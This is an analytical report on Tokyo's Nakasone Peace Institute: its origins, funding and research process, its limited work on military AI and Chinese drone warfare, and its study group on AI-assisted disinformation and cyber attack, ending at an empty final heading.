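# The Nakasone Peace Institute on military AI, technology competition and Japan's security

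## The institute and how its research is made

The Nakasone Peace Institute (NPI) is a private think tank in Tokyo that works on diplomacy, security and economic policy, and it mostly advises the Japanese government. Former prime minister Yasuhiro Nakasone founded it in 1988. Its work on technology centres on cyber attack, disinformation and economic security, which means protecting a country from coercion or harm through trade, supply chains, infrastructure and technology. Military AI is a much smaller subject there. *2025年度(令和7年度)事業報告*, its annual report for April 2025 to March 2026, lists 49 commentaries, reports and proposals that it put on its website, none with AI in the title. One webinar that year covered the use of AI to detect disinformation.

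### Founding and leadership

Nakasone was prime minister from 1982 to 1987 and sought closer defence ties with the United States. In January 1983 his cabinet agreed to allow transfers of Japanese military technology to the United States, an exception to rules under which Japan exported almost no arms. The idea of a think tank also dates from his time in office. According to *Milestones*, a history on the Nakasone Peace Institute's website, Nakasone saw that Japan had few influential public-interest bodies doing research on politics and economics, and wanted one comparable to the leading institutes abroad. In the founding letter of May 1988, he described a dangerous transition in which American and Soviet leadership was declining and nothing had yet replaced it, and complained that Japan's voice was still too weak for its new standing.

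The institute opened as a private body, the International Institute for Global Peace, on 28 June 1988. On the same day the cabinet directed six ministries and agencies, including the Foreign Ministry, the Defense Agency and the trade ministry, to cooperate with it as needed. It changed its English name to the Institute for International Policy Studies in 1993, and its older papers carry that name. On 1 January 2018 it became the Nakasone Peace Institute, after its founder. The change was meant to make its origins clearer, according to its annual report for fiscal 2017, *平成29年度 事業報告*.

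Nakasone chaired the institute until his death in 2019. The Nakasone Peace Institute's *当研究所の新会長に麻生太郎氏が就任* (2021), a press notice, reports that the institute's boards unanimously elected Taro Aso chair on 22 October 2021. Aso had been prime minister in 2008 and 2009 and was then vice president of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. The founder's son Hirofumi Nakasone, a former foreign minister who sits in the upper house of parliament, became president on 20 April 2023, according to the Nakasone Peace Institute's *本研究所の新理事長に中曽根弘文氏が就任* (2023). He succeeded Ichiro Fujisaki, a former ambassador to Washington. Aso and Nakasone still held these posts in the year to March 2026. The Nakasone Peace Institute's *Officers* page lists two vice presidents: Tadao Yanase, an executive of the telecommunications group NTT and former senior trade official, and Kunio Umeda, a former ambassador to Vietnam.

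Shin Kawashima, a China specialist and professor at the University of Tokyo, is the institute's fifth executive director of research. His four predecessors were all professors at either the University of Tokyo or Keio University.

### From grant to report

The Nakasone Peace Institute is small. Its budget for fiscal 2021 (April 2021 to March 2022) projected an income of ¥239 million, a little over $2 million. Interest on its endowment made up ¥97.7 million of that, subsidies and grants ¥84.4 million, membership fees ¥45.7 million and commissioned work ¥10.5 million. The subsidies had nearly doubled from ¥45 million the year before, while fees had fallen from ¥77.2 million. Public money was therefore replacing some of the members' money, at least in that year.

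Salaries came to only ¥53.4 million, which would not stretch to a large staff. Much of the staff comes on loan instead. The  

describes the research staff, in its profile *Nakasone Peace Institute*, as mostly people whom ministries and businesses second for two years. Companies also support the institute as members, and in fiscal 2022 there were 32 of them.

The Nakasone Peace Institute's *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 補助事業実績報告書*, its report to the Foreign Ministry on a research subsidy for fiscal 2022, gives the fullest account of how the institute produces a study. That year was the last of a three-year project on the security risks of advanced technology. Because the institute was assessing its own work for its funder, the report is a better guide to its procedures than to how well the project succeeded. The institute wrote that its staff consisted of researchers, officials on loan from ministries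 and employees on loan from companies.

The institute began choosing its theme by talking to officials. It wrote that it used such talks to learn what policymakers needed and to set its topics. It discussed responses to information warfare with senior Foreign Ministry staff in April 2022, and cyber security in June. Over the rest of the year its researchers held seven more meetings, with the National Security Secretariat (which coordinates security policy for the prime minister), the government's cyber security centre, the Defense Ministry, the communications ministry and the army's staff office. Four of the seven were about active cyber defence, which means detecting and disabling an attacker's systems before or during an attack. The ministry expects grantees to consult officials in this way, and its form has a heading for how well the grantee has understood officials' needs and another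 for how actively it has spread Japan's positions abroad.

Three study groups of institute staff and outside experts then took up the themes. The first covered the economy and society, the second covered space, cyber and advanced technology, and the third covered digital strategy and international norms. The institute counted 27 researchers across the three groups, but one name appears twice, so there were 26 people.

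Satoru Mori, a Keio University professor formerly at Hosei University, linked the two technology groups. Jun Nagashima, a retired air force lieutenant general, chaired the space and cyber group. He had worked in the National Security Secretariat, left the service in 2019 and joined the institute in 2020. By December 2024 he was also Japan's ambassador to Burkina Faso, according to the Nakasone Peace Institute's staff profile, *NAGASHIMA Jun* (2024). Jun Osawa, the staff researcher on cyber security, has since risen to the same rank as Mori and has testified before the lower house's Cabinet Committee, according to the institute's website. Heigo Sato, a professor at Takushoku University, chaired the group on digital norms in fiscal 2022.

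The space and cyber group had nine members. Besides Mori, Nagashima and Osawa, they included a researcher from the Defense Ministry's institute, another from an air force research centre, a consultant from the insurer Tokio Marine's risk business and a brain scientist from a state communications laboratory. They met seven times between June 2022 and February 2023 to discuss subjects such as the war in Ukraine and the coming revision of Japan's security strategy. The digital norms group started late and held its nine sessions on five days, four of them in February and March 2023. The institute conceded that this left little time to publicise the results.

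Much of the research was done outside these meetings, and Osawa did a good deal of it alone. The institute's published position on cyber policy is therefore largely Osawa's. The institute named Osawa as the sole researcher for its studies of active cyber defence and of hybrid warfare, which combines military force, cyber attack, disinformation and economic pressure. Osawa also shared the study of information warfare with one other member.

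Briefings came before the final report because the government was about to rewrite its strategy. In December 2022 Fumio Kishida's cabinet adopted three security documents. The National Security Strategy sets Japan's diplomatic and defence aims for about ten years. The National Defense Strategy sets out how the armed forces should meet them, and the Defense Buildup Program covers equipment and spending, about ¥43 trillion over five years. The three documents committed Japan to acquiring missiles that can strike an attacker's bases, and the National Security Strategy introduced active cyber defence as policy. In October 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said her government would aim to revise all three during 2026.

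The institute's researchers spent much of 2022 talking to people who could influence those documents. In May they briefed ten politicians from the ruling and opposition parties on hybrid warfare, and in November ten younger politicians from the ruling camp. Between those briefings they spoke to individual members of parliament, Finance Ministry staff, the security committee of the opposition Democratic Party for the People and the management of the *Nikkei* newspaper. The institute later claimed that this work had led to the strategy's passages on active cyber defence and information warfare.

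The written report followed in spring 2023, after the decisions it might have informed. This order makes sense for a think tank that wants to affect policy, but outsiders could read the full argument only once the strategy was in force.

### Whose view a text carries

The institute labels its publications by type but does not state in its annual report whose views each one represents. The byline is the best guide. Policy proposals issued in the institute's own name, such as its 2005 proposal for constitutional reform and its ten proposals on economic security in 2023, represent the institute's position. Some proposals are issued in the name of a study group and represent that group's views.

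A study-group report is looser. The space and cyber group's 2023 report has seven chapters, each by a single author, and the chapter on commercial space does not have to be consistent with the one on hybrid warfare.

The institute's summaries of guest talks present the speaker's views. For example, it published a summary of a talk on disaster risk and climate change that Rajib Shaw, a Keio professor, gave to the economy and society group in October 2022. It also publishes talks by senior Foreign Ministry officials as commentaries, so a text on its website may effectively be the ministry's opinion.

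Articles that affiliates publish elsewhere are their own work, not the institute's. Osawa wrote about Japanese cyber policy for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, and Kawashima writes regularly for *The Diplomat*. The distinction is not entirely clear, since the institute included such articles in the project results it reported to the Foreign Ministry. Most of the texts on the institute's own website should also be attributed to it with caution, because 42 of the 49 from the year to March 2026 were signed commentaries and only three were policy proposals.

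### What the ties give and what they put at risk

The institute's closeness to government gives it knowledge that a university department would struggle to get. Its researchers sit on panels of the Foreign Ministry and the National Security Secretariat, and can find out which powers an agency lacks before anyone has drafted a bill. Staff on loan from companies know how firms buy, ship and protect things. The leadership also gives the institute access abroad. Aso met South Korea's president in November 2022, a month before the institute's annual forum with a South Korean partner.

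The institute depends on the ministries and companies that support it. The Foreign Ministry paid for the technology project, helped to set its topics, supplied speakers, sent observers and assessed the result. Companies pay fees in return for briefings and recordings of seminars, and one of the institute's vice presidents works for NTT, which has a commercial interest in cyber policy. These ties are more likely to affect which questions the institute studies than what it concludes, and they don't show that a ministry or company ever changed a conclusion. Officials who want a new power have more reason to ask for a study of how other countries use it than of whether Japan should have it.

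Affiliates criticise the government under their own names. In the Nakasone Peace Institute's *NPI Quarterly* (2023), Kawashima warned that Tokyo's stock phrase about peace and stability in the Taiwan Strait might lead Beijing to think that Japan would accept a peaceful unification. In the same issue, the economist Takao Komine called on the government to drop its population target of 100 million, which he considered out of reach. These signed articles are weaker evidence of independence than a critical proposal from the institute itself would be.

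The Nakasone Peace Institute calls itself non-partisan in its fiscal 2026 plan, *2026年度(令和8年度)事業計画* (2026). The safeguards it describes are mostly financial. An outside firm audits its accounts, and the secretariat, not the researcher, approves spending. The institute also follows the education ministry's guidelines on research misconduct. None of these rules covers who may alter or block a recommendation.

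## Military AI and the defence of Japan

The institute has published little on military AI, and most of it responds to China. The main pieces are a short warning in 2022 about Chinese drones, a 2023 report on new technology and war, and two brief references in a set of proposals from March 2025. The warning in particular is hard to understand without some idea of what the Chinese military wants from AI.

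### What the Chinese military expects of AI

Intelligentised warfare is the Chinese military's term for future war built on AI, networked sensors and unmanned systems. In a 2015 white paper, the Chinese government told its forces to prepare for "informationised" war, in which the side with better information and networks wins. In 2019 it wrote that war was still becoming more informationised, but that intelligentised warfare was starting to appear. In *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, Masafumi Iida (2020) of the Japanese Defense Ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies traced the idea through Chinese military newspapers and journals.

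Most of the Chinese writers expected commanders and machines to make decisions together, because no human staff could keep up with the data from a modern battlefield. They disagreed about how much to hand over. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science would vary the machines' authority by level of command. Machines would control fast tactical actions such as air, missile and network defence, but people would take direct command when an action was politically sensitive or the setting was complex. In campaign planning, machines would do part of the work of choosing targets and allocating resources. People would still decide whether to start or end a war and would control weapons of mass destruction. Li Minghai of the National Defense University went further and foresaw neural networks that could make strategic decisions without human involvement.

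In unmanned combat, machines would fight at the front while people commanded from the rear. Swarms interested the Chinese writers most. Lan Shunzheng, a think-tank researcher, expected 3D printing to make small drones cheap enough to use by the hundreds and sometimes thousands. A swarm can lose some drones and keep operating, and it forces the other side to spend heavily on defence. Over the sea, drones could replace crewed patrol aircraft in finding and following ships. They could also jam enemy electronics, act as decoys or relay the signals that guide long-range missiles.

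The contest over perception, or cognitive warfare, aims to weaken opposing commanders' ability to decide and their will to resist.

In 2020 Iida found that the Chinese authors broadly agreed on this picture, but saw no sign that China was organising units or deploying weapons around it. Some also warned that leaders might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers would die, and that algorithms might fail because of deception or conditions their designers had not foreseen. By April 2025 Jun Nagashima, who chaired the institute's space and cyber group, saw China making practical preparations. He wrote for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2025), another Tokyo think tank, that China was adapting civilian technology for military use to prepare a combat system that integrates people and machines.

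### Drones over the East China Sea

The Nakasone Peace Institute gave its most specific warning about intelligentised warfare in March 2022, in *米中関係における主な論点と提言*. Its study group on US–China relations wrote that the Chinese military was speeding up its preparations for such warfare, and that Chinese unmanned patrol aircraft were flying over the East China Sea more often. The group thought these aircraft might come to fly routinely and autonomously, carry heavier weapons and operate in swarms. Masaaki Yatsuzuka of the Defense Ministry's institute, who had written about intelligentised warfare in 2019 and whose work Iida cites, was a member of the group and probably influenced the passage a good deal.

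The study group did not work out what these changes would mean for Japan, but the way Japan polices its airspace gives a reasonable indication. When an unidentified aircraft approaches, the air force sends up fighters, whose pilots identify it by sight and warn it by radio. They may fire on a crewed intruder only in self-defence or a similar emergency. In its March 2020 report to the Foreign Ministry, *技術革新がもたらす安全保障環境の変容と我が国の対応*, the Institute for Future Engineering had already asked how the usual measures would apply if China sent an unmanned aircraft into Japanese airspace. In February 2023 the government relaxed the rules for unmanned aircraft and balloons, so that pilots may also fire on them to protect people on the ground or the safety of air routes.

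Routine flights would mostly use up Japan's money and flying hours. A drone can stay up for a day or more while its operators change shifts on the ground, whereas every scramble adds wear to a fighter and tires its crew. The air force would have to decide which drones to meet and which to follow on radar, or send up drones of its own. This change is already well under way. The Defense Ministry's Joint Staff recorded a fall in scrambles against Chinese aircraft of all kinds, from 575 in fiscal 2022 to 464 in fiscal 2024, but reported Chinese drones more often over the same period. Many of them flew between Taiwan and Yonaguni, Japan's westernmost island.

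A drone's remote pilot can hear a warning and turn back, and jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone. Both methods might fail against an autonomous drone that chooses its own route. Japan would also find it harder to tell a deliberate intrusion from a software fault, and China could claim a fault in either case.

If drones carried heavier weapons, the air force would have less time to decide whether to shoot. An unarmed patrol drone that gets through can collect information, but an armed one could hit a radar station or a ship. The air force might therefore have to decide while the drone was still in international airspace, where the 2023 rule does not apply.

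A drone swarm could exhaust Japan's defences. Fighters cannot escort hundreds of drones one by one, and an air-to-air missile costs far more than a small drone. Japan would need guns, jammers and cheap interceptors, with software to match them to targets. Commanders would then be under pressure to let the software fire without human approval, an approach Yuan and colleagues recommended for Chinese air defence.

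Swarms are probably the most distant of the four. Keishi Ono (2026), also of the Defense Ministry's institute, noted in lecture slides that each drone still needed its own operator. He put Ukraine's drone output at 5,000 in 2022 and 4 million in 2025, with 7 million planned for 2026. Mass production in Ukraine thus came well before autonomy, and Japan may face large numbers of human-controlled drones before it faces a true swarm.

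The study group's recommendations were much more general than its warning. It called for a deeper policy debate about intelligentised warfare, specific measures to follow from that debate, and support for the economy and technology so that Japan could compete in strategic emerging fields. It named no weapon, budget, law or responsible ministry. This is partly because the report is a six-page summary of a year's meetings, but an official who already shared the group's worry would have learned little from it about what to do.

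The government made its own specific plans for unmanned systems. The Defense Buildup Program of December 2022 set aside about ¥1 trillion for them over five years. According to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026), the ministry was spending ¥100.1 billion on them in fiscal 2026 to start SHIELD, a layered coastal defence that combines many kinds of drones. Nothing connects these decisions to the study group's report, and the war in Ukraine is enough to explain them.

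### The two technology study groups

AI was part of the institute's three-year technology project from the beginning. The institute's outline of the project for the Foreign Ministry listed AI first among the technologies that benefit society but that hostile states and groups can also use to attack or disrupt it. Nagashima, who led the space and cyber group, set out his starting point in an August 2020 institute note, *領域横断の安全保障を考える*. He expected AI to be at the core of a new wave of technology that would join the virtual and physical worlds, so Japan would have to defend both together. His military examples, however, came from space, and included China's destruction of a satellite in 2007 and a Russian anti-satellite test in orbit in July 2020.

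None of the group's sessions in 2020 or in the project's final year had AI in its title. The four sessions in 2020 dealt with working methods, defence across domains, cyber security and the effect of digital technology on space, according to the institute's list. The institute came closer to the subject in two seminars on drones, both listed in its grant report. One, in May 2022, was on the drone war in Ukraine, and the other, in June, was on what the performance of drones there implied for Japan's defence.

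Three chapters of the group's 2023 report deal with military technology in general. Nagashima wrote on innovation and the new domains of security. Masashi Okuyama, a strategy specialist, wrote on how technology and people relate in new kinds of war, and a researcher from the air force's research centre wrote on advanced technology and the defence of Japan. The other four chapters cover hybrid warfare, technology companies in the Ukraine war, protection against cognitive attack, and commercial space. Okuyama's subject is the closest to the question of what people should still decide in war.

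Heigo Sato's study group on digital strategy and international norms looked at how countries make rules for technology. Sato wrote about international norm-making in general. Other members wrote about China's cyber diplomacy and data rules, Europe's digital market, Britain's international technology strategy and the formation of new technology norms. In its grant report, the institute listed the making of international norms for AI and similar technologies among the group's findings. None of the seven chapter titles refers to weapons. The member closest to military questions was Kosuke Saito of Sophia University, who published an article on American AI strategy in a disarmament journal in May 2022, several months before the group first met.

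The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a separate body, examined the legal questions about unmanned weapons in a two-year project on the law of new forms of war. The resulting book has one chapter on the operation of unmanned weapons and another on their regulation under international law. Nagashima and Jun Osawa, the institute's cyber researcher, contributed to the book, but on other subjects.

### Nagashima's case for shared military AI

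Nagashima's 2025 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, which gives his personal views, discusses AI in war more fully than any of the institute's proposals. He expected AI to speed up the whole cycle of an attack, from finding a target with drones and satellites to hitting it with guided weapons. He also expected it to sort large amounts of data for commanders and present the results so that they could understand them quickly. He pointed out that Ukraine and Israel were already using AI for targeting.

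He saw three problems. People often cannot see how an AI system reached a decision or say who is accountable for it. Biased data or algorithms could lead to mistakes, including the accidental bombing of civilians and unwanted escalation. Weapons that attack without human judgement also raise an ethical question. To address the lack of accountability, he proposed "responsible AI", meaning systems that people constantly monitor and can interrupt.

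Much of his argument concerns whether allies can fight together. If each country builds military AI in its own way, their systems may be incompatible and their forces unable to operate jointly. Nagashima compared this with NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, when European forces lacked equipment that the Americans had. He wanted Japan and the United States to state openly that they would build AI-based forces able to operate together, and to align doctrine and strategy as well as equipment. He also wanted Japan to help write international rules. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had not agreed even on a definition, and he expected the United States to lead less under its "America First" policy, so he argued that Japan should work with the European Union and Asian democracies.

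Nagashima's case for common systems is persuasive, since Japan plans to fight alongside American forces and could hardly do so with software that cannot share targeting data. His position on human control is less complete. Faster attacks are hard to reconcile with constant human supervision, especially in defence against a swarm, and he did not say which decisions a person must always make. Yuan and colleagues gave a more exact answer for China, though they left far more to machines than Nagashima would probably accept. Nagashima also did not discuss the risk that, with common systems, Japan might come to depend on American software whose limits on firing it had not set.

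### The March 2025 proposals

The Nakasone Peace Institute states its own position on defence most clearly in *Pioneering a New Era of Japan-US Relations*, a set of proposals it issued on 27 March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. It first advises Japan not to openly distrust Washington or to start "loudly advocating for 'strategic autonomy'", meaning here independence from the United States. It warns that China, Russia and North Korea would take such talk as a sign that the alliance was weakening.

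The institute's top priority was strengthening Japan's own defences. It called for a defence budget above 2 percent of gross domestic product after fiscal 2027, with stable funding, provided ministries also gained the staff to use it. It proposed five-party security talks with South Korea, Australia, the Philippines and New Zealand, provisionally named "Pacific 5", and joint meetings of the foreign and defence ministers of Japan, the United States and Australia. It said Japan should work with American forces to develop operational concepts, train, improve command and control and make bases harder to knock out. The institute also wanted the United States to relax its limits on arms exports to allies, and Japan to buy advanced American weapons while keeping a balance with equipment made at home.

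AI appears twice in the document. In the section on Russia, the institute recommended closer work with the United States on AI, quantum computers, cyber security and space, because Russia and China were cooperating in those fields. In the section on the alliance, it listed AI and hypersonic technology among the things that could help Japanese and American forces operate together. It did not say what the AI should do or who should control it. It also made no recommendation on unmanned systems, so the subject was no longer part of its main advice on defence three years after the study group warned about Chinese drones.

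### Human control and the wider debate

The Japanese government has gone further on this question than the institute. In July 2024 the Defense Ministry published its first basic policy on AI. It chose seven areas for using AI, including target detection, command and control, unmanned systems and cyber security, and described AI as support for human judgement. In June 2025 it issued guidelines for AI in the development of defence equipment, with stricter checks for systems that carry more risk. Japan had also told the United Nations in May 2024 that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.

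Japanese views differ mainly on what should come first. A Defense Ministry advisory board argued in April 2026 for adopting AI faster. The institute took a similar position in its 2025 proposals, which called for technological superiority and closer cooperation with American forces, but it did not say how fast the ministry should move or discuss the risks of hurrying. The security scholar Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi has warned against letting technology lead defence planning. The institute's position is also close to his, since it put operational concepts, training and command ahead of AI in its list of alliance tasks, though it did not explain the order.

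Umi Ariga has argued that middle powers should build the rules for military AI. Nagashima agrees in substance, and Sato's group studied how countries make such rules, so people at the institute could have developed the idea. But the institute left military AI out of its 2025 proposals on relations with Europe, where Japan would look for partners. The proposals neither support nor challenge the government's position on human control of weapons. This is a gap for a body that advises on defence, because more drones and faster attacks will make that position harder to keep.

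### The 2026 revision of the security documents

The government is rewriting the three security documents, and the drafts give AI a much larger role than the institute's proposals do. According to 新浪军事's *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026), the news agency Kyodo reported on 23 September 2026 that full use of AI would be central to strengthening Japan's defences, and that the draft Defense Buildup Program called for more than 50,000 unmanned systems. If each system needed its own operator, as Ono says drones still do, operating them would take more than a fifth of Japan's roughly 220,000 service personnel. The systems would not all operate at once, but a force that already struggles to recruit has a strong reason to let one person control many machines.

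The ruling Liberal Democratic Party adopted its recommendations in June. China Military Online's *Hasty revision of "Three Security Documents" exposes Japan's impetuous drive* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists among them much higher defence spending and an end to restrictions on arms exports. The party opened a further round of debate on 11 November, a day after talks with its partner, the Japan Innovation Party. The Defense Ministry was then considering five subjects, including unmanned systems and the defence of the Pacific coast, as 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *自民、安保三文書の改定へ党内議論を開始*.

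The press reported an outline of the new National Security Strategy the same day. National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese outlet relaying Japanese reports in *日本推动年内修订“安保三文件”*, describes a plan to strengthen diplomacy, defence, the economy, technology, information and human resources together. The plan also covers cognitive warfare. The defence strategy would emphasise the ability to stop an attacker from succeeding, together with the United States, as well as greater capacity to keep fighting and a reorganisation of the armed forces.

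Yuichi Hosoya, a Keio University professor whom the institute listed as a senior fellow in fiscal 2022, sits on the government's expert panel for the revision. According to the panel's minutes, he attended a session on diplomacy and the transformation of defence on 8 June 2026. The minutes give members' opinions without names, so they do not show what he argued. The institute's call for spending above 2 percent fits the direction of the revision, but much of the ruling party wanted the same thing.

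The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported in *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* that, as of 4 December 2026, the government aimed to complete the documents by 18 December and the expert panel was due to report the week before. The panel was likely to support keeping Japan's three non-nuclear principles, which ban possessing, making or admitting nuclear weapons, but to note that some people wanted to discuss the ban on admitting them.

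## Generative AI, cyber attack and information warfare

One of the institute's study groups looks at cyber attack and propaganda together. Jun Osawa, the institute's cyber researcher, chairs the group. The Nakasone Peace Institute's *Research Project for the Risks in Information Sphere released Implementation Report* (2024) gives its English name as the Research Project for Risk in the Information Sphere. At its sessions, one or two specialists give a talk, the group discusses it, and the institute later summarises it.

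Osawa made the group's central argument in a July 2024 talk, which the Nakasone Peace Institute summarised. He argued that China and Russia use cyber attack and information warfare together, while Japan assigns cyber warfare to different offices from information and psychological warfare. In the Russian pattern he described, teams of trolls spread false stories while hackers flood websites with traffic until they fail, or steal documents and leak them. If different officials guard networks and track propaganda, they might not realise that a theft of documents and an embarrassing story belong to the same operation.

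He wanted Japan to continuously monitor attackers' activity on networks. For propaganda, he advised analysts to start from the attacker's narrative, meaning the story that connects separate claims, and then to watch the news events that feed it and the accounts and sites that spread it. For example, separate claims aimed at Taiwan and South Korea all attacked trust in the United States. Around Taiwan's January 2024 election, false posts claimed that American forces would not come to the island's aid and that Washington would build a biological weapons laboratory there. A news site run by a Chinese company told South Koreans that the United States used its allies as a testing ground, and University of Toronto researchers found similar sites in Japan.

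This is a good argument for sharing information between offices but a weaker one for merging them, because protecting a power company's network and judging a political rumour take different skills and, in a democracy, different legal powers. The summary of Osawa's talk includes no plan for reorganising the ministries.

### Four kinds of attack

Tomoko Nagasako of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-affiliated body, gave the group a talk classifying cyber attacks in September 2024. She had worked with Osawa on the institute's 2022 study of information warfare. According to the Nakasone Peace Institute's account of her talk, older kinds of cyber attack either destroy functions, for example by wiping a ministry's computers, or steal information. A newer kind manipulates information by spreading falsehoods or a slanted narrative. Hybrid attacks both steal and manipulate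 information.

Her example of a hybrid came from August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Hackers, apparently Chinese, took over digital signs, including screens in convenience stores and at a railway station, and displayed messages warning the United States to stay away from Taiwan and insisting on "one China". Osawa also cited the visit, adding that attacks that flood Taiwanese websites with traffic had increased.

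The hacked signs fit Osawa's argument better than Nagasako's category. The hackers had to break into a system, so this was a job for cyber security staff, but the hackers' aim was to display a message, and any data they took hardly mattered. The direct damage was also slight, since a shop can switch off a screen. Photographs and news reports spread the messages much further than the screens did. The group discussed this problem in July 2024, when members asked how the mass media should report material already spreading online.

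### What generative AI adds

Nagasako thought generative AI had made manipulation easier and more sophisticated. People without advanced skills could now make convincing articles, pictures and videos in bulk. Propagandists attacking Lai Ching-te, now Taiwan's president, could make many variations of one mocking image and see which spread. The Russian group Doppelganger was using AI to make images in many languages. This matters in Japan, where people have often recognised foreign propaganda by its clumsy Japanese.

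Osawa cited an April 2024 Microsoft report on Storm-1376, a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party that targeted Taiwan's election with AI-generated material. He called this the first case of a state using such material to try to sway a foreign vote. At the same session, Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Advanced Science described AI news presenters from 20 to 30 companies on Chinese platforms, and foreign-looking avatars that spread false claims abroad. Some of the material, including TikTok videos of fake Russian soldiers, was for Chinese viewers.

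The speakers had much better evidence that people make deepfakes and other disinformation than that it changes minds. Tsuchiya noted that fact-checkers quickly exposed the deepfakes in Taiwan's election, and Lai won. Most of the Japanese deepfakes Nagasako described, including ones of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, were probably pranks. Members of the group also warned against overestimating disinformation.

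In 2024 Nagasako advised people to spot fake images by looking for blurred edges, odd fingers and hair, and vague faces in group pictures. This advice is less useful now because newer image models make far fewer of these mistakes. Tsuchiya had already warned that people might soon need AI to recognise a fake. Nagasako's other suggestions should stay useful for longer, including marking where content came from and "prebunking", or warning people about a false story before it reaches them.

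She also described Operation Overload, a Russian method that exploits fact-checkers. The operators post a falsehood, spread it and then ask fact-checkers to investigate it. The requests waste the checkers' time, and a published correction can expose new readers to the story. The flood of fakes also makes people feel that they can trust nothing. Nagasako warned that too many official alarms about disinformation could have a similar effect and turn people against elections and the press.

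By April 2026 the Defense Ministry's science and technology advisory board expected AI to do much more of this work. The board wrote that AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks, could draft posts and rebuttals and distribute them with little human help. Other agents could find weak points in a network, break in and move through it. Both kinds of attack would therefore continue in peacetime, which supports Osawa's case for watching them together. But the board put public opinion in a "cognitive" domain and cyber attack in an "information" domain, a division much like the one he had criticised.

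### China's idea of controlling cognition

Several speakers traced Chinese methods to *zhinaoquan*, or control of the brain, a term modelled on control of the air. Nagasako explained its origins in a September 2025 talk summarised by the Nakasone Peace Institute. *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese officers, argued for fighting by every available means. In 2004 the Chinese military adopted "three warfares": legal warfare to make its own actions look lawful and the enemy's unlawful, public opinion warfare to raise morale at home and lower it among the enemy, and psychological warfare to break the will to resist. In 2014 Chinese theorists added the mind as a separate field of operations.

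In practice, she said, a ministry makes a claim at a press conference, state media repeat it on social networks, and friendly influencers spread it further. Some state outlets have accounts in Japanese. From August 2023, China used this method against Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, calling it "nuclear-contaminated water". Automated accounts passed off an old simulation of radioactive fallout from the 2011 disaster as a forecast for the water. Investigators later linked those accounts to an opinion-manipulation system made by i-Soon, a Chinese company that worked for the police and security ministries.

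Nagasako's main subject was the effort to divide Japan and Taiwan. Gao Zhikai, of a think tank linked to the Chinese government, claimed in 2024 that a tenth of Taiwan's people had Japanese ancestors and that many of them were stubborn supporters of independence. Taiwanese fact-checkers put the number of such descendants at about 6,000. Propagandists also told the Taiwanese that Japan would abandon them in a war. One video put false Chinese captions on a real speech by Shigeru Ishiba, who was about to become prime minister, so that he appeared to order Japan's forces to stay out. The makers did not need AI because they kept his original Japanese audio.

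The evidence of Chinese direction varies in strength. The i-Soon evidence is strong because it connects particular accounts to a state contractor. Osawa only suspected that the party's propaganda department was behind the water campaign. In other cases, a post matched Beijing's line, which may mean only that its author agreed with Beijing.

### Sakana AI's analysis

In December 2025 Junya Ishii, who manages defence intelligence projects at Sakana AI, showed the group an AI product that his company sells for this kind of work. Sakana AI is a Tokyo start-up that counts national intelligence among its main businesses. His case study began with an answer in parliament on 7 November 2025, in which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under Japanese law, this is an attack on a close partner that threatens Japan's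 own survival, and it allows Japan to use force. China protested strongly against her remark.

According to the Nakasone Peace Institute, Sakana AI first collected a very large number of social media posts about relations between Japan and China. Its software identified the narratives in them and grouped these by several criteria. The analysts then described each group, traced how it spread and assessed its influence. They also examined how extreme the language was and whether it might be propaganda, and compared the results with diplomatic events. Ishii covered platforms other than X and compared posts in different languages.

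A separate tool checked particular claims and explained its verdicts. It found that a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement contained errors and that some foreign reports of Japan declaring it would defend Taiwan were inaccurate. The institute's summary includes no other specific findings, and it does not give the number of posts, a list of narratives, an error rate or the method's limits.

The presentation therefore describes what the company offers without showing how well the software works. A proper test would run the software on posts from accounts whose operators are already known, and count the propaganda it missed and the ordinary people it wrongly flagged. The test would also include false claims that help Japan's case, since both published examples corrected statements that hurt Japan's case. Ishii promised to report to the group again.

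### The institute's claim of influence

The Nakasone Peace Institute credits its 2022 briefings with putting active cyber defence and preparation for information warfare into the National Security Strategy. It also reports that former defence ministers and ruling-party politicians said they now understood which policies were needed. In briefing them, Osawa could draw on his research into how the United States and other countries had practised active cyber defence since about 2015.

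The government's own record, *新たな国家安全保障戦略等の策定に関する有識者との意見交換* (Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, 2022), shows many other possible sources. Officials preparing the strategy consulted 52 outside experts in 17 sessions between January and July 2022. Osawa was not one of them. Four people with roles at the institute did attend, including Satoru Mori and Heigo Sato, but under other titles and in sessions on strategy, technology and space. Jun Murai and Motohiro Tsuchiya of Keio University and Toshio Nawa of the Cyber Defense Institute spoke at the cyber security session on 4 April. The record does not show who gave which opinion. One expert said that active cyber defence would first need a national body with strong leadership. Others called information warfare a new threat and wanted Japan to organise against it quickly.

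Other institutes were making similar proposals. In July 2022 the Research Institute for Peace and Security (2022), in *危機に抗して国家の総合力を発揮できる安全保障戦略*, called for an urgent debate on countermeasures to cyber attack, including whether these required new laws, and for a specialised government organisation for public communication. Its president, Hideshi Tokuchi, was also an adviser to the Nakasone institute, so the two were not fully independent. In October ROLES (2022), a research group at the University of Tokyo, proposed in *国家安全保障戦略改訂に向けた提言* that the National Security Secretariat or a similar body should direct the whole government's response to disinformation. The Foreign Ministry had funded that research through the same subsidy programme that paid for the Nakasone institute's work.

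Officials may also have influenced the institute, which consulted them when it chose its topics. Osawa kept the space and cyber group informed of the needs of the National Security Secretariat, which was in charge of drafting the strategy. He probably helped officials and politicians explain and defend an idea that several people were already promoting. The evidence for the institute's stronger claim, that its briefings produced the policy, is its own account and the order of events.

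### From strategy to law

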